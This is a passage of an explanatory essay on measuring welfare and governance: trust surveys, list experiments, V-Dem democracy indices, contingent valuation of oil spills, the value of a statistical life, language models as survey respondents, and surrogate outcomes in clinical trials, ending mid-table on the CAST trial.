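The UN experts accept that GDP's narrow focus is also a strength. It yields one number that people can compare between countries and over time, and statisticians publish it every quarter. Several indicators on the proposed dashboard appear two to four years late, by which time the government responsible for the results may have left office. Some people the experts consulted warned that a complicated alternative would entrench GDP as the default.

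Market prices also let statisticians avoid many of the difficult judgments that the other measures require. Statisticians do not have to decide how many haircuts are worth as much as a bicycle, because buyers and sellers have already set the prices. Those prices depend on who has money to spend, so they are not a neutral measure of welfare, but they are much easier to check than a weight that a committee chose.

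A broader total could also be less useful for GDP's original purpose. Suppose a recession puts a million people out of work, and they spend the time cooking, repairing their homes and looking after relatives. A total that included this unpaid work might hardly fall, just when the finance ministry needed a warning that wages and tax revenue were dropping. This is a good reason to keep GDP narrow and publish other measures beside it, but not a reason to measure how well people live by GDP. In North America, for example, healthy life expectancy stopped improving in the early 2010s and began to fall before the COVID-19 pandemic, while GDP per person continued to grow.

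## Measuring legitimacy, trust and the quality of democracy

A country could do well on income, health and leisure under rulers who seized power by force. People who care how a country is governed therefore also want to know whether its government is legitimate, whether citizens trust it and how democratic it is. Few of the answers are in official records, so researchers mostly ask citizens or experts.

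### A right to rule and the belief in it

"Legitimacy" can mean a government's right to rule (*normative legitimacy*) or people's belief that it has that right (*descriptive legitimacy*). Sociologists have studied the belief since Max Weber. Surveys can measure how many people hold it, but not whether the government has the right to rule.

Suppose a general loses an election, jails the winner and takes over every newspaper and broadcaster. For twenty years, schools teach that he won. An honest, anonymous survey then finds that 95 percent of citizens believe he has a right to rule. His government scores high on descriptive legitimacy, but on most theories it has no right to rule, since the belief rests on his own lie. Conversely, a false rumour of fraud can destroy people's belief in a government that won fairly.

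Philosophers disagree about whether a government's right to rule comes from the consent of the governed, fair procedures or good results. Someone who thinks good results are enough might defend a general's rule if the country had prospered under it. Researchers can check whether officials counted the votes honestly, but they need a moral argument to say how much honest counting matters.

Trust and approval differ from legitimacy. People trust a government when they expect it to act honestly and competently, and they approve of it when they think it is doing a good job. Someone who voted against the prime minister may dislike his policies and doubt his promises, yet pay her taxes willingly because she accepts that he won. Someone else may approve of a military government's handling of the economy and still think it should give up power.

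### What trust surveys record

The largest regular survey of trust in government comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. The 2025 survey covered 33 members and five countries applying to join. *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (OECD, 2026) reports that, on average across the member countries surveyed, 40 percent of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43 percent had low or no trust. People tended to trust the police, the courts, local government and the civil service considerably more.

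Average trust fell between 2021 and 2023 and has hardly moved since, but trust in individual countries has changed much more. In Greece it dropped from 32 to 24 percent between 2023 and 2025 (ot.gr, 2026). The United States did not take part, but Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports 27 percent from a separate poll that used the same question.

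The OECD says its survey records how people see government action compared with what they expected. Trust in Greece could therefore have fallen because the government got worse, because Greeks began to expect more, or because they learned of faults that had been there for years. In the last case, the fall would reflect a better-informed public. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be trust in those who deserve it, and the percentage of people who trust a government doesn't show whether it deserves their trust.

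Only 31 percent of people think the political system gives people like them a say in what the government does, according to the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026). Those who do are much more likely to trust the government. Being heard may build trust, but people may also feel heard and trust the government simply because their party is in power.

### Opinions people are afraid to state

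These surveys rely on people saying what they think. Under a repressive government, someone who distrusts the leader may tell a stranger the opposite. A *list experiment* lets researchers estimate how many people in a group hold an opinion without any one of them admitting to it.

Researchers divide people into two groups at random. The first group reads four harmless statements and reports how many of them, but not which ones, they agree with. The second group reads the same four and a sensitive fifth. Suppose the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so both should agree with about 2.0 of the harmless statements, and the rest of the second group's average comes from the fifth:

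2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6, or about 60 percent of people.

Someone who answers "three" hasn't revealed whether the fifth statement is among them.

The political scientist Timothy Frye and his co-authors used this method in Russia in early 2015, when Vladimir Putin's approval ratings were extremely high. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), they estimated his support at about 80 percent, within 10 percentage points of what people said when asked directly, and concluded that most of his popularity was genuine. The gap was wider in later surveys, but the researchers warned that the method might have produced part of it.

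The results for China were very different. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found that more than 90 percent expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments put support between 50 and 70 percent. The experiments also suggested that fear of repression keeps about 40 percent of citizens from joining protests against the regime.

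List experiments have several weaknesses:

- They are imprecise. If 2,000 people answer a direct question and 60 percent say yes, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. If the same people take part in a list experiment and their counts have a standard deviation of 1, it is about 9 points.
- Some answers give people away. If the fifth statement expresses support for the leader, a person who answers "zero" has admitted to not supporting him. Researchers try to choose harmless statements so that few people agree with all or none of them.
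- People may lose count. If a longer list makes the second group miss 0.1 statements on average, the estimate falls from 60 to 50 percent.
- The fifth statement may change how people respond to the other four, for example by making them wary of the whole survey.

Losing count is a particular problem when the sensitive statement expresses support, because the error looks the same as hidden opposition. Frye and his co-authors checked for it by running the experiment with statements that people had no reason to lie about, and found signs of a small error. Carter and her co-authors call their estimate of support in China an upper bound, since some people may be too frightened to answer honestly even in a list experiment. But miscounting would lower the estimate, so true support could also be higher. A small counting error still can't explain a gap of 20 to 40 points, so there is fairly strong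 evidence that Chinese citizens hide some opposition, though weaker evidence of how many do.

### Concepts whose meaning is in dispute

If people mean different things by "democratic", even honest answers would not show which of two countries is more democratic. The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term *essentially contested concepts* in 1956 for concepts whose proper use people will always dispute. People use such a concept to praise something that has several parts, and they rank those parts differently. Democracy was one of Gallie's examples. Some people see it mainly as the power of citizens to choose and remove governments, others as an equal chance for everyone to reach political office, and others as the constant participation of citizens in political life.

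Suppose one country has fair elections but little other political activity, while another has lively local assemblies but elections that rarely change the government. Someone who cares most about being able to vote governments out will rank the first country higher, and someone who cares most about participation will rank the second higher. Each may have a clear and complete ranking, so this problem differs from incommensurability, where even one person with a settled idea of what to compare cannot rank the two options.

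Better instruments cannot settle this kind of dispute, but researchers can say which conception they are measuring and offer several measures for people who hold different ones. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, has separate indices for electoral, liberal, egalitarian, participatory and deliberative democracy. V-Dem calls democracy an "essentially contested term" and expects other researchers to take its indicators apart and recombine them.

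### How V-Dem turns expert ratings into scores

V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 experts. About 85 percent are academics, and about two-thirds are citizens or residents of the country they rate. They answer narrow questions, such as whether the media are biased against opposition parties, rather than rating how democratic the country is overall. For each question, they choose from a few levels, each with a written description. Five or more experts typically rate each indicator, working independently.

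Experts may agree about the facts and still choose different levels because some are stricter. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, set out the statistical model that deals with this. In outline, an expert gives a country level k or higher when

z + e > t_k,

where z is the country's true position on the indicator, e is the expert's error in perceiving it, and t_k is that expert's own threshold for level k. Suppose a strict expert gives the top level, 4, only to countries above 2.0, while a lenient one gives it to any country above 1.0. A country at 1.5 will get a 3 from the strict expert and a 4 from the lenient one, although they see it in exactly the same way. The model estimates the thresholds, the size of each expert's errors and the countries' positions together. It gives less weight to experts whose ratings often go against those of their colleagues.

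This works only if different experts rate some of the same cases. An expert on Norway and an expert on Chad may have no country in common, so a difference between their ratings could reflect the countries themselves or how strictly each expert rates. V-Dem therefore asks experts to rate *anchoring vignettes*, which its *Methodology* describes as hypothetical cases. If the expert on Chad gives an imaginary country a 3 and the expert on Norway gives it a 2, the expert on Norway is probably stricter. The vignettes serve the same purpose as the shaded circles in the research on life satisfaction. Some experts also rate several real countries, which provides more shared cases.

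V-Dem then combines the indicators into indices from 0 to 1. The electoral index covers suffrage, elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. It is the mean of two numbers, a weighted average of the five scores and their product. With equal weights, a country that scored 1 on four of them and 0.2 on clean elections would have an average of 0.84 and a product of 0.2, so its index would be 0.52. As in the Human Development Index, multiplying limits how far high scores can make up for a low one.

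The liberal index adds checks on the government, the rule of law and civil liberties. If P is the electoral index and L is the score for these protections, the formula is

liberal democracy = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L.

A country with perfect legal protections but no electoral democracy scores 0.25, because half of the total depends on having both. V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with 0.5 for electoral democracy and 1 for legal protections would score 0.5 overall. Someone with a different conception of democracy could reasonably choose another formula.

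### V-Dem's 2026 figures

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. They found 44 countries moving toward autocracy and 18 moving toward democracy. The size of the decline in the world average depends heavily on how they weight the countries:

| How countries count in the average | Peak on the liberal index | Fall since the peak | Last time the level was this low |
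|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | More than 50 years ago |

The share of the world's people living in autocracies rose from 50 percent in 2005 to 74 percent in 2025. India has more than a sixth of the world's population, so its reclassification from democracy to autocracy accounts for much of that rise.

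V-Dem's steering committee describes the same data more calmly in its statement on the new release. It notes that more countries declined than improved between 2015 and 2025, but that most were about as democratic at the end of that period as at the start. The two accounts are compatible, because declines in a few very large countries can lower the average weighted by population while most countries stay where they were.

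The United States' score on the liberal index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest fall of any country. V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the new score, and such ranges should contain the true value about two times in three. The fall came mostly from weaker checks on the president, weaker rule of law and less freedom of expression. Election scores hardly changed, partly because experts rate elections only in years when they take place.

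### The dispute over democratic decline

In 2023 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether the world was becoming less democratic. They looked at indicators that require little judgment, such as whether ruling parties lose elections. If leaders were undermining democracy to stay in power, they should be winning more often, but ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly steady rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit tried to get around it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. Governments jailed more journalists, though fewer journalists were killed.

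Little and Meng suggested that experts may have become gloomier as news about threats to democracy multiplied. V-Dem's model corrects for one expert being stricter than another, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. If all experts become stricter together, then

change in score = true change + change in the experts' shared bias.

A 10 percent fall from 0.41 is only about 0.04 on the index, so a small shift in shared standards could explain all of it. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, a comment on the dispute, agrees with Little and Meng and argues that earlier claims of a decline were overstated.

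*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, a 2024 reply by Knutsen, Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers, argues that elected leaders now weaken democracy by subtler means, such as putting pressure on courts, journalists and civic groups. Counts of election results will miss much of this. Leaders can also learn to avoid whatever outsiders count. For example, one test for election fraud checks whether some digits occur too often in the official results, because people who invent numbers tend to favour some digits. Once researchers had publicized the test, officials could evade it by choosing digits at random, an example of Goodhart's law.

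Knutsen and colleagues also checked the index that Little and Meng had built from 12 of their indicators. China, a one-party state, scored a perfect 1.00 every year from 1982 to 2017, even in the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Only four of the indicators had data for China, and a constitutional limit on the leader's terms was enough to raise its score from 0.50. Turkey scored highest in 1980, the year its army seized power. Little and Meng had said their index was meant to summarize world trends, not grade single countries, so these cases do not refute them directly. But data were also missing more often for countries whose scores on V-Dem's index were falling, which would hide a decline in the world average too.

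"Objective" indicators also involve judgment. In one of the election datasets that Little and Meng used, two people coding the same case agreed 83 percent of the time on average. Even complete agreement would not make an indicator valid. Knutsen and colleagues imagine a rule that counts a country as democratic if its name includes the word "democratic". Everyone would apply the rule in the same way, but it would classify North Korea as a democracy.

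The experts could be biased even if the criticism of the objective indicators is right. V-Dem lets experts revise their old ratings, and those who had grown more pessimistic might be expected to lower them. Fewer than 1.4 percent changed any rating, and those who did had no tendency to lower them. This is weak evidence against bias, since busy experts may not bother with revisions. The differences between countries are stronger evidence. Between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries clearly declined on the electoral index, 11 clearly improved and more than 100 did neither. If experts everywhere had grown more pessimistic, scores should have fallen more evenly.

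*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts' pessimism about democracy worldwide lowers their ratings of their own countries. The experiment involved 334 V-Dem experts, 88 percent of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. Half were asked about the world before being asked about their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), they rated their country's trend at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the other half. That difference could easily be due to chance (95 percent interval −0.11 to 0.02). Unexpectedly, the experts who were asked about the world first were significantly more pessimistic about the quality of local restaurants.

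The experiment makes a strong bias less likely, but reading one question first is a much weaker influence than years of alarming news. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues looked for signs of the bias in 19 waves of surveys about American democracy and found none, though they say they could not test the hypothesis directly. Researchers who work with V-Dem ran several of the tests that found no evidence of this bias in its data.

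The American scores for 2025 show how much the choice of indicators matters. An index based on election results would rate the country a healthy democracy, because the party in power had lost the 2024 election and handed over the presidency. V-Dem's experts recorded one of the steepest one-year falls in data going back to 1789. News coverage of American politics was intense, which is when experts would be most likely to share a bias. Still, the fall of 0.18 is more than four times the fall in the equally weighted world average since 2012, and it is concentrated in the parts of government where experts reported specific changes. Large falls in single countries are therefore better supported than small movements in the world average.

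Language models can be biased even though they have no moods, which limits their use as an independent check on the experts' ratings. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) asked two language models from 2024 V-Dem's questions on 53 indicators in 171 countries, for less than €150. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave lower average ratings than the experts in about 80 percent of countries, and Meta's Llama-3.1 gave higher ones in 97 percent. The differences were largest for the countries on which the experts disagreed with one another. Averaging the two models' ratings removed most of the difference, but only because their errors happened to be in opposite directions, which nobody could have known without the experts' ratings. Seraphine Maerz, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, has proposed a more limited role, in which the models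 would collect facts with references for each country and indicator, and the experts would check these before giving a rating. Critics could then see what evidence a score was based on, which V-Dem's experts do not currently record.

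## Putting prices on lives and nature

A democratic government has to decide how much its citizens should pay to protect a coastline or to prevent deaths from dirty air. Clean coastlines, unlike haircuts, aren't bought and sold, so they have no market price. To put a figure on such benefits, economists either survey people about how much they would pay or study what people do when they can trade money for safety.

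### How contingent valuation works

*Contingent valuation* is a survey method in which researchers ask people what they would pay for a good that is not sold in any market. The answers are "contingent" because they depend on the situation the survey describes. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* lists cleaner air at the Grand Canyon among the goods valued this way.

Economists need the method mainly for *passive-use value*, the value people place on something they never use or visit. A fishing crew that loses a season's catch can prove its lost income, but a woman in Ohio who is sorry that oil has killed seabirds in Alaska may not change anything she buys or does. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) reports a saying among economists that passive use "leaves no behavioral trace".

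### The Exxon Valdez survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. The economist Jerry Hausman and two colleagues valued the lost recreation there at about $4 million. The state of Alaska, which expected to sue Exxon, paid Carson and colleagues to estimate the passive-use loss to the whole American public.

They spent 18 months developing the questionnaire and then interviewed 1,043 people from a random sample of American homes. The interviews took 40 minutes, almost half of it spent explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, and each household would pay a special tax once. Interviewers asked whether the person would vote for the plan at a stated cost, which varied at random:

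| One-time tax | Share voting for the plan |
|---|---|
| $10 | 67% |
| $30 | 52% |
| $60 | 51% |
| $120 | 34% |

People who voted for the plan then heard a higher price, and everyone else heard a lower one. The researchers used both answers to estimate a median of about $30, meaning half of households would pay at least that much. Multiplying this by roughly 91 million English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion.

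The yes-or-no format has an advantage over asking people to name a sum, because people who can name any figure might exaggerate to make a point. If someone wants the plan at a price of $60, their best choice is to vote for it.

The median shows which tax would win a vote, but the public's total loss depends on the mean, because people who care a great deal also lose a great deal. To get a cautious estimate of the mean, the researchers counted everyone at the bottom of their price range:

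0.029 × $5 + 0.150 × $10 + 0.157 × $30 + 0.157 × $60 + 0.132 × $120 + 0.088 × $250 ≈ $53.60.

The $53.60 mean counts the 29 percent of people who would pay less than $5 as paying nothing. The 9 percent who would pay more than $250 account for $22 of it. This mean gives a total of $4.87 billion, and a different statistical model gives $7.19 billion. The same answers can therefore support damages of under $3 billion or over $7 billion, depending on which average a court uses.

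Carson and colleagues chose the lowest of these totals. They also kept it down by showing no photographs of oiled birds and counting "not sure" as a vote against. When another organization repeated the survey nationally two years later, the results were almost identical. This shows that the survey is repeatable but, as with a school test, it doesn't show that it is valid.

Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, on top of more than $2 billion it had spent on spill response and restoration. Accounts differ on whether the company had seen the survey's results by then.

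### The panel's rules and the Deepwater Horizon survey

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing oil-spill damage, asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether courts could rely on such surveys. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, set out demanding guidelines. Researchers should:

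- interview a random sample, preferably face to face, and keep refusals low
- ask for a vote on a stated tax, allow people not to answer, and ask them why they voted as they did
- ask what people would pay, not what compensation they would accept
- describe the programme accurately, and remind people of similar places that are undamaged and of other uses for their money
- choose the design that gives the lower value when in doubt
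- show that people's answers respond adequately to the size of the damage

The panel favored low values because people tend to promise more than they pay. In one experiment it cited, researchers asked one group whether they would give money to keep water flowing in two Montana rivers, and asked another group to give money on the spot. More people said they would give than actually gave, but the amounts they named were about the same size as the real gifts.

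The panel concluded that surveys which follow its rules are "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". It also wanted the government to value a few standard spills, so that later surveys could ask respondents whether a new spill was worse than Standard Spill B but less bad than Standard Spill C. The standard spills would have served as fixed points, like those on a thermometer, but the panel would have let a jury of experts set their values.

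A larger test came after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the biggest maritime oil spill in American history. A team working for NOAA estimated that households would pay $17.2 billion to prevent another spill like it, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Value of damage caused by BP oil spill* (2017). That is about six times the Exxon Valdez figure, but prices had nearly doubled since then and there were more households. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Putting a value on natural assets* (2017) presents the survey as an answer to criticisms of the earlier work. For example, the team described more kinds of damage to some households than to others, and the households that heard about more damage were willing to pay somewhat more.

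### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

This check was aimed at the most damaging objection to contingent valuation, *insensitivity to scope*, meaning that people offer about the same amount however much of the good they would get. In the best-known experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. The number of birds was 2,000 for one group, 20,000 for another and 200,000 for a third, yet the average offer was no higher for the larger numbers. If each group had offered an average of $50, the implied value of a bird would have been 2.5 cents in the first group and 0.025 cents in the third.

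Critics concluded that people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause. If so, multiplying their answers by the number of households would measure how many people like to feel generous, and would be a poor measure of the damage the oil did.

One flaw in the experiment was that shoppers read that 2,000 birds were much less than 1 percent of the population and that 200,000 were about 2 percent, so they may have thought both losses were negligible. It is also unreasonable to expect offers to rise in proportion to the number of animals. As a commenter on the forum post *Scope Insensitivity* points out, a person who would spend $100 to save 10 swans may not have $1 million to save 100,000. These points could explain why offers rise slowly, but it is harder to explain why they would not rise at all.

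Carson replied in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that there were more than 30 tests in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good, far more than critics had acknowledged. He and his colleagues maintain that well-designed surveys produce values that change with the amount of the good. But results can depend on the kind of test. In *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999), when separate groups each valued one set of species, they offered to pay more for the larger set, but people who valued both sets did not.

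When Hausman and Carson returned to the dispute in 2012, Hausman called the method hopeless. He argued that people overstate what they would pay, that their answers change too much when the question is about compensation, and that a bare rise with scope is too easy a test. He wanted answers to add up:

value of A + value of B once A is provided = value of A and B together.

Suppose a household says in a survey that it would pay $40 to clean one lake and, after paying that, another $30 to clean a second. It should then be willing to pay $70 for both. If it offers only $45 when asked about both at once, at least one of its answers is wrong. Hausman thought policymakers would do better with no number than with one from such a survey. Carson thought these surveys were a practical alternative where prices do not exist, and that critics were judging them by their worst examples.

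The evidence supports Carson on one point, since a loss that thousands of people would pay to avoid is not zero. But a court also needs damages to be larger for a worse spill, and by roughly the right amount. Passing an ordinary scope test shows only that people say they would pay more to avoid a larger loss.

### Paying to keep and accepting to lose

Arrow and colleagues acknowledged that, for damage already done, the correct measure is the compensation people would accept. If the public owns Prince William Sound, people should not have to pay to keep it clean. The panel still told researchers to ask what people would pay, because it expected people to exaggerate when asked about compensation. Carson and colleagues add that people find questions about compensation implausible because they do not think of a public coastline as theirs to sell.

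The most people would pay to keep something and the least they would accept to lose it can differ even when everyone answers honestly. A villager with $2,000 can't pay more than that to save a river, but might refuse $50,000 to let a factory ruin it. The difference should be small for goods with close substitutes and large for those with none. People also dislike losing what they already have, which widens the difference. In a series of experiments, people who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted about twice as much to sell it as others would pay for one.

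The difference between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up hardly matters for a mug. But who has the legal right to a river can determine which measure applies, and so whether protecting the river looks worth the money. The estimates of what free digital services are worth are based on how much compensation people would want for giving them up, which tends to make the estimates higher.

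### The value of a statistical life

Governments also have to value small changes in the risk of death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $120 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $12 million, and on average one fewer person would die. Economists call this amount the *value of a statistical life*:

value of a statistical life = amount each person would pay ÷ reduction in risk = $120 ÷ (1/100,000) = $12 million.

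US agencies set their own figures, which in recent years have generally been around $12 million. These figures describe what people will pay for a little more safety when they do not know whose life it will save. They do not imply that a person would agree to die for $12 million, or that a rescue team should give up on a trapped miner after spending that much.

Some estimates of the value of a life come from wages and others from surveys. If workers earn $1,200 more a year in jobs with an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the implied value of a life is $12 million. But workers may not know the risk, or may have no safer job to choose. Surveys avoid these problems, but the amount people say they would pay may not rise in proportion to the benefit. If they would pay $120 to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000 but only $150 to cut it by 2 in 100,000, the estimate falls from $12 million to $7.5 million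 when the survey asks about the larger cut.

### The Environmental Protection Agency stops counting in dollars

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, which can enter the lungs and bloodstream. The change appeared in a rule that weakened pollution limits for power-plant turbines, according to KIOS's *EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). The agency still estimates its rules' costs to industry in dollars.

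Human Rights Watch's *US Will Stop Considering Pollution's Cost to Health* (2026) reports that when the EPA tightened the limit on fine particles in 2024, it projected 4,500 fewer early deaths and net health benefits of up to $46 billion by 2032. That is about $10 million for each death avoided, so a value of a statistical life near that amount would account for almost all of the benefit.

The EPA now says that its old methods gave the public "a false sense of precision", and that the effects have become more uncertain as emissions have fallen. In Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, a spokeswoman insists that the agency still considers the harm to health even when it does not monetize it. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, replied that the agency could publish a range of estimates, as it has done before. The legal scholar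 Richard Revesz told KIOS that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore when the costs have one. HealthDay's *EPA May Stop Assessing Health Benefits When Setting Air Pollution Rules* (2026) lists the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that has long criticized the agency's calculations, among the change's supporters.

The EPA is right that a single figure can hide a lot of uncertainty, about both the number of deaths and the value of preventing each one. But a figure can be useful without being precise. The agency had estimated that each dollar spent on meeting the 2024 limit could bring up to $77 in health benefits. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, the benefits would be more than seven times the cost. If a rule's estimated costs and benefits were close, uncertainty could make it unclear which was larger, and giving a range would show that.

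The EPA said the change would last until it has enough confidence in its models, but gave no date for resuming the calculations. HealthDay reports that legal experts expect court challenges. Outside economists can still make their own estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that dirtier air after the repeal of American standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780 billion in harm. Regulators do not have to give that estimate as much weight as they would give their own.

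### Should anyone set these prices?

Some philosophers object to pricing lives and nature at all, however good the surveys. Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. We use a tool, respect a person and may be in awe of a wilderness, and she thinks pricing them treats all three as things to use. She also doubts that wages in dangerous jobs show what workers think their lives are worth, since many take such jobs to support their families.

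Mark Sagoff objects that these calculations confuse what people want as consumers with what they believe as citizens. He asked his students about a ski resort Disney had planned for a wild valley in California. Many said they would enjoy going there, but nearly all opposed building it. Their answers were consistent, because the first was about their own pleasure and the second was about what the country should do.

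A survey that asks people to vote on a tax seems to address them as citizens, which partly answers Sagoff's point. But their votes may then express views about what is right, and adding up such views may not measure anyone's loss. About 18 percent of the people in the Exxon Valdez survey protested, unprompted, that the oil companies should pay the whole cost. They tended to vote against the tax, so a moral objection to the question lowered the estimated value of the Sound. When Carson and colleagues adjusted for these protests, the median rose from $30 to $37.

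Michael Sandel worries that putting a price on a good can change it. Residents of a Swiss village were much less willing to accept a nuclear waste site when researchers added an offer of money, apparently because they had seen accepting it as a civic duty and the money looked like a bribe. He also objects that poor people may accept risks for money only because they need the money. Like market prices, willingness to pay gives more weight to people with more money, but an agency can reduce this bias by valuing every statistical life equally.

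Defenders of pricing reply that every budget sets a price anyway. If a ministry rejects a $2 million crash barrier that would prevent one death, it has valued preventing that death at less than $2 million, whether or not anyone writes the number down. If the ministry also spends $50 million per death prevented on railway safety, it could save 25 people on the roads for the cost of saving one on the trains.

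This is a strong argument for comparing the cost of saving lives across programmes, and Anderson and Sagoff can accept it because it compares lives only with other lives. It is a weaker argument for a single dollar value. To decide how much to spend on safety in total, the ministry must weigh lives against schools and parks. If these goods are incommensurable, its past budgets show what it chose but don't reveal a correct exchange rate. A price can still be useful as a public statement of the choice, which voters can dispute.

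### Language models as survey respondents

A good contingent valuation survey is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried asking language models the questions. The results suggest that models often predict the direction of people's preferences correctly but get the amounts wrong.

In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a published survey about water quality in American rivers. They asked each model to advise a household on how to vote, rather than answer as a member of the public, so that a contradiction would count as bad advice. The tax ranged from $20 to $3,000 a year for five years. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote all 600 times in the first round, even when a family earning $75,000 would have paid $3,000 a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini recommended yes 87 percent of the time at that price.

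The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, voted yes less often as the tax rose and passed every test of scope that the researchers could score. They never valued the whole region below the local river area inside it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o did in five of eight comparisons. But Claude Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times those of the people in the original survey, and GPT-5.6 Terra's about six times. Both models' values also rose much faster with income than people's usually do.

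A model may be able to pass these tests without weighing rivers against money. Alexander and Kling note that it could recommend a fixed share of income and reduce it for distant rivers, and that it may have learned from economists' published work what they expect. The models that nearly always voted yes may also have been reacting to the wording or order of the options, which the researchers had not yet varied.

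Other tests also find the amounts unreliable, but the errors differ in direction. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a study of laptops in which GPT-3.5's values for storage and memory were 64 to 90 percent of people's. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, found that models consistently traded money against travel time, but at different rates from people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models, found that even the best imitated survey respondents less well than a conventional statistical model did.

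Models imitate people more accurately when given more information about them. The working paper *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) used models to predict how much money people would want for giving up digital and other goods. Details beyond age, income and the like made the predictions significantly more accurate, though accuracy varied between goods and between groups of people. Researchers have to collect those details from real people, so a model used this way extends a survey rather than replacing it. An oil-spill case would also still need human answers because the law compensates the public for its losses, so a model's answers can serve as evidence only as predictions of what the public would say.

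## Outcomes that take years to appear

Some important outcomes can be measured without surveys or prices. A hospital can count how many of its heart patients are alive after ten years, and a tax office can add up what a school's former pupils earn at 30. But these numbers are available only long after someone had to choose the patients' drugs or the pupils' textbooks.

Delay does the most harm to trial and error, in which people use each result to plan the next attempt. Suppose a designer needs 1,000 successive rounds. If each result takes a minute, the work takes just under 17 hours. If each result takes five years, the work takes 5,000 years, and a designer with a forty-year career will see only eight results. Running trials side by side lets people test more options in each round but doesn't shorten the round. A ministry could try 1,000 lesson plans at once, but it would still have to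 wait five years to improve on the best of them. Faster computers, including those that train AI, can shorten the one-minute rounds but not the five-year ones.

### Surrogate outcomes and Prentice's criterion

People who can't wait years for an outcome often use a *surrogate outcome*, an early result that stands in for the later, more important one. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live.

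In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do to be valid. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The surrogate therefore has to predict the later outcome, and it has to capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. If W records whether someone received the treatment, S is the surrogate and Y is the later outcome, the main condition is

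P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing whether the patient had the treatment does not improve our prediction of what will happen later.

Suppose 10 percent of people with high blood pressure have a stroke within five years, compared with 4 percent of people with normal blood pressure. A drug lowers blood pressure to normal in 500 of 1,000 patients who had high blood pressure. If Prentice's condition holds, the number of strokes falls from 100 to 70. But suppose the drug also makes blood clot more easily, which adds 4 strokes per 100 patients at either level of blood pressure. The number of strokes then rises to 110, so the drug causes more strokes than it prevents even though it improves the surrogate. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

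The clinical trial guidance *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that researchers need treated patients' later outcomes to check the main condition directly, but they chose a surrogate to avoid waiting for those outcomes.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

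Some heart attack survivors have frequent extra heartbeats, which are a risk factor for sudden death. Several drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it was reasonable to hope they would also save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild or no symptoms.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and managed to suppress the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75 percent. Only these patients went on to the main part of the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned each one to a drug or a placebo. For two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, the results after an average of ten months were:

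| | Drug | Placebo |
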